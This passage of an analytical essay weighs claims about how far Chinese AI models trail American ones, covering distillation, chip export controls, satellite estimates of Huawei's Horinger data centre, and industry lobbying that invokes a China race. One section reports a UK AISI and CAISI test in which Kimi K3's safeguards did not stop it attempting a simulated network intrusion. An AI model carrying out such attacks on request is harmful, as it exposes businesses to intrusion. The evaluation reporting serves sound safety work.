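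If American companies blocked distillation and nothing else changed, the growth in the gap between American and Chinese models would in principle show roughly how much distillation had been reducing it. But on 16 November Washington said it would also tighten its restrictions on advanced chips. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under both pressures. If they do, supporters of chip controls and opponents of distillation will each be able to attribute the wider gap to the policy they favored.

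Uneven abilities could be another clue to distillation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third on an independent index of general ability. But it did much worse than the leading American models at breaking into computer systems, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why. The public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a company that copied their answers would learn little about hacking. The pattern does not hold for all six accused companies, however. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lagged the American models by about four months in hacking, which was less than its lag in overall ability.

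Reuters found no Chinese government documents instructing companies to distil American models, though Beijing encourages distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. According to a US official, when American officials complained in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This evidence points more to the state tolerating the distillation of American models than to the state directing it.

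### Chips and the Horinger data centre

Epoch AI has estimated China's computing power much as the CIA once counted Soviet missile silos. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies mainly on satellite photographs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye calculated how much electricity the computers could use, based on the size and number of the site's cooling units. Blurred fan blades in one image suggested that the cooling was running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

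They concluded that the Horinger site has the power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. They thought two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger.

One site does not show China's total computing power, but other evidence suggests a large gap in domestic production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot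 know how China uses its computing power without requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

People can use the gap in computing power to argue for opposite policies, much as they did with the doubled estimate of Soviet military spending. If Chinese companies are only about seven months behind with so few chips, export controls may have failed because skill or distillation has made up for the shortage, or they may be the only thing keeping the companies from catching up. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* takes the second view, and warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

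Choosing between these readings requires estimating how much better Chinese models would be with more chips, and the size of Horinger alone is not enough to estimate that.

### Who argues for a race

Many of those who warn loudest about Chinese AI would profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer's May 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces their argument through advertisements, lobbying and company submissions to the government.

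The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang also told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government or military spending, because private investment appears to have been higher in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

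OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. The company had used the argument before. In 2017 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

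Other companies have used the same threat to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival depended on beating China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

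Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports. He argues that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Such controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

None of this proves that the warnings are false or insincere, and Transformer accepts that some people who make them have legitimate concerns. Transformer has connections of its own through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which has close links with Anthropic and also funded two research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips. Citing competition with China is not much help in choosing a policy, because Anthropic gives it as a reason to stop selling China advanced chips and Nvidia gives it as a reason to keep selling them.

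### The case for concern

There are good reasons to worry about Chinese AI that do not depend on what these companies say. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They had asked Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to.

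The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and the simulation had no defenders. But Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3's weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model or monitor everyone who used it. If the model breaks into a company's network, the harm to the company is the same however Moonshot built it.

A seven-month lag also gives governments little time. If an American model acquires a dangerous ability in January, a Chinese one may have it by August. Legislatures rarely pass laws that quickly, and companies may need longer to repair old software.

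The evidence about what China wants is weaker. In 2017 the government said it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But as Transformer points out, China's main AI plan does not mention AGI. Its priorities are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.

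Public plans are a poor guide to secret intentions, so the absence of AGI from one of them is little reassurance. Transformer's better evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. Such a move would be hard to hide because it would involve enormous buildings and power supplies. It could still begin later, particularly if Chinese leaders came to believe what American companies say about AGI.

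Transformer argues that Americans have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. That would be mirror-imaging, the error Team B said it found in American estimates of Soviet aims. Team B thought the estimates made the Soviet Union look too much like a cautious America, whereas this projection would make China look too much like Silicon Valley. Mirror-imaging can therefore exaggerate a threat as well as hide one.

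### Who plays the threat down

Nvidia, which would earn a great deal from selling chips to China, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". An industry council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who had invested in several AI companies, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. His argument may be right, but it assumes that China would be less dangerous with better chips than with an independent chip industry.

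Chinese officials have mixed interests. They gain from describing distillation as ordinary, because that weakens the case for sanctions, and Chinese developers gain when people credit their success to their own talent. But neither group has much reason to play down the quality of Chinese models. China Daily celebrates a gap of 3%, and American companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation can cite the same figure as a warning. The lag in months has barely changed, but neither the newspaper nor the companies benefit from pointing this out.

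The main difference from 1976 is that outsiders can check claims about the models themselves. On 20 July 2026, analysts were predicting that Kimi K3 could narrow the American lead within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days later, the British and American institutes published results that put the model well behind in hacking, though not in everything. By contrast, the CIA took about eight years to correct its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy, and nobody outside the government could repeat the tests.

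Checking how a company built its model is much harder. Chinese researchers publish some of their methods, as Reuters found, but the best records of who has been copying American models through distillation belong to the American companies that run those models. These companies compete with the firms they accuse, and they lobby for the rules that would follow if Washington believed them. Team B's members, by contrast, argued from secret evidence that the government had collected.
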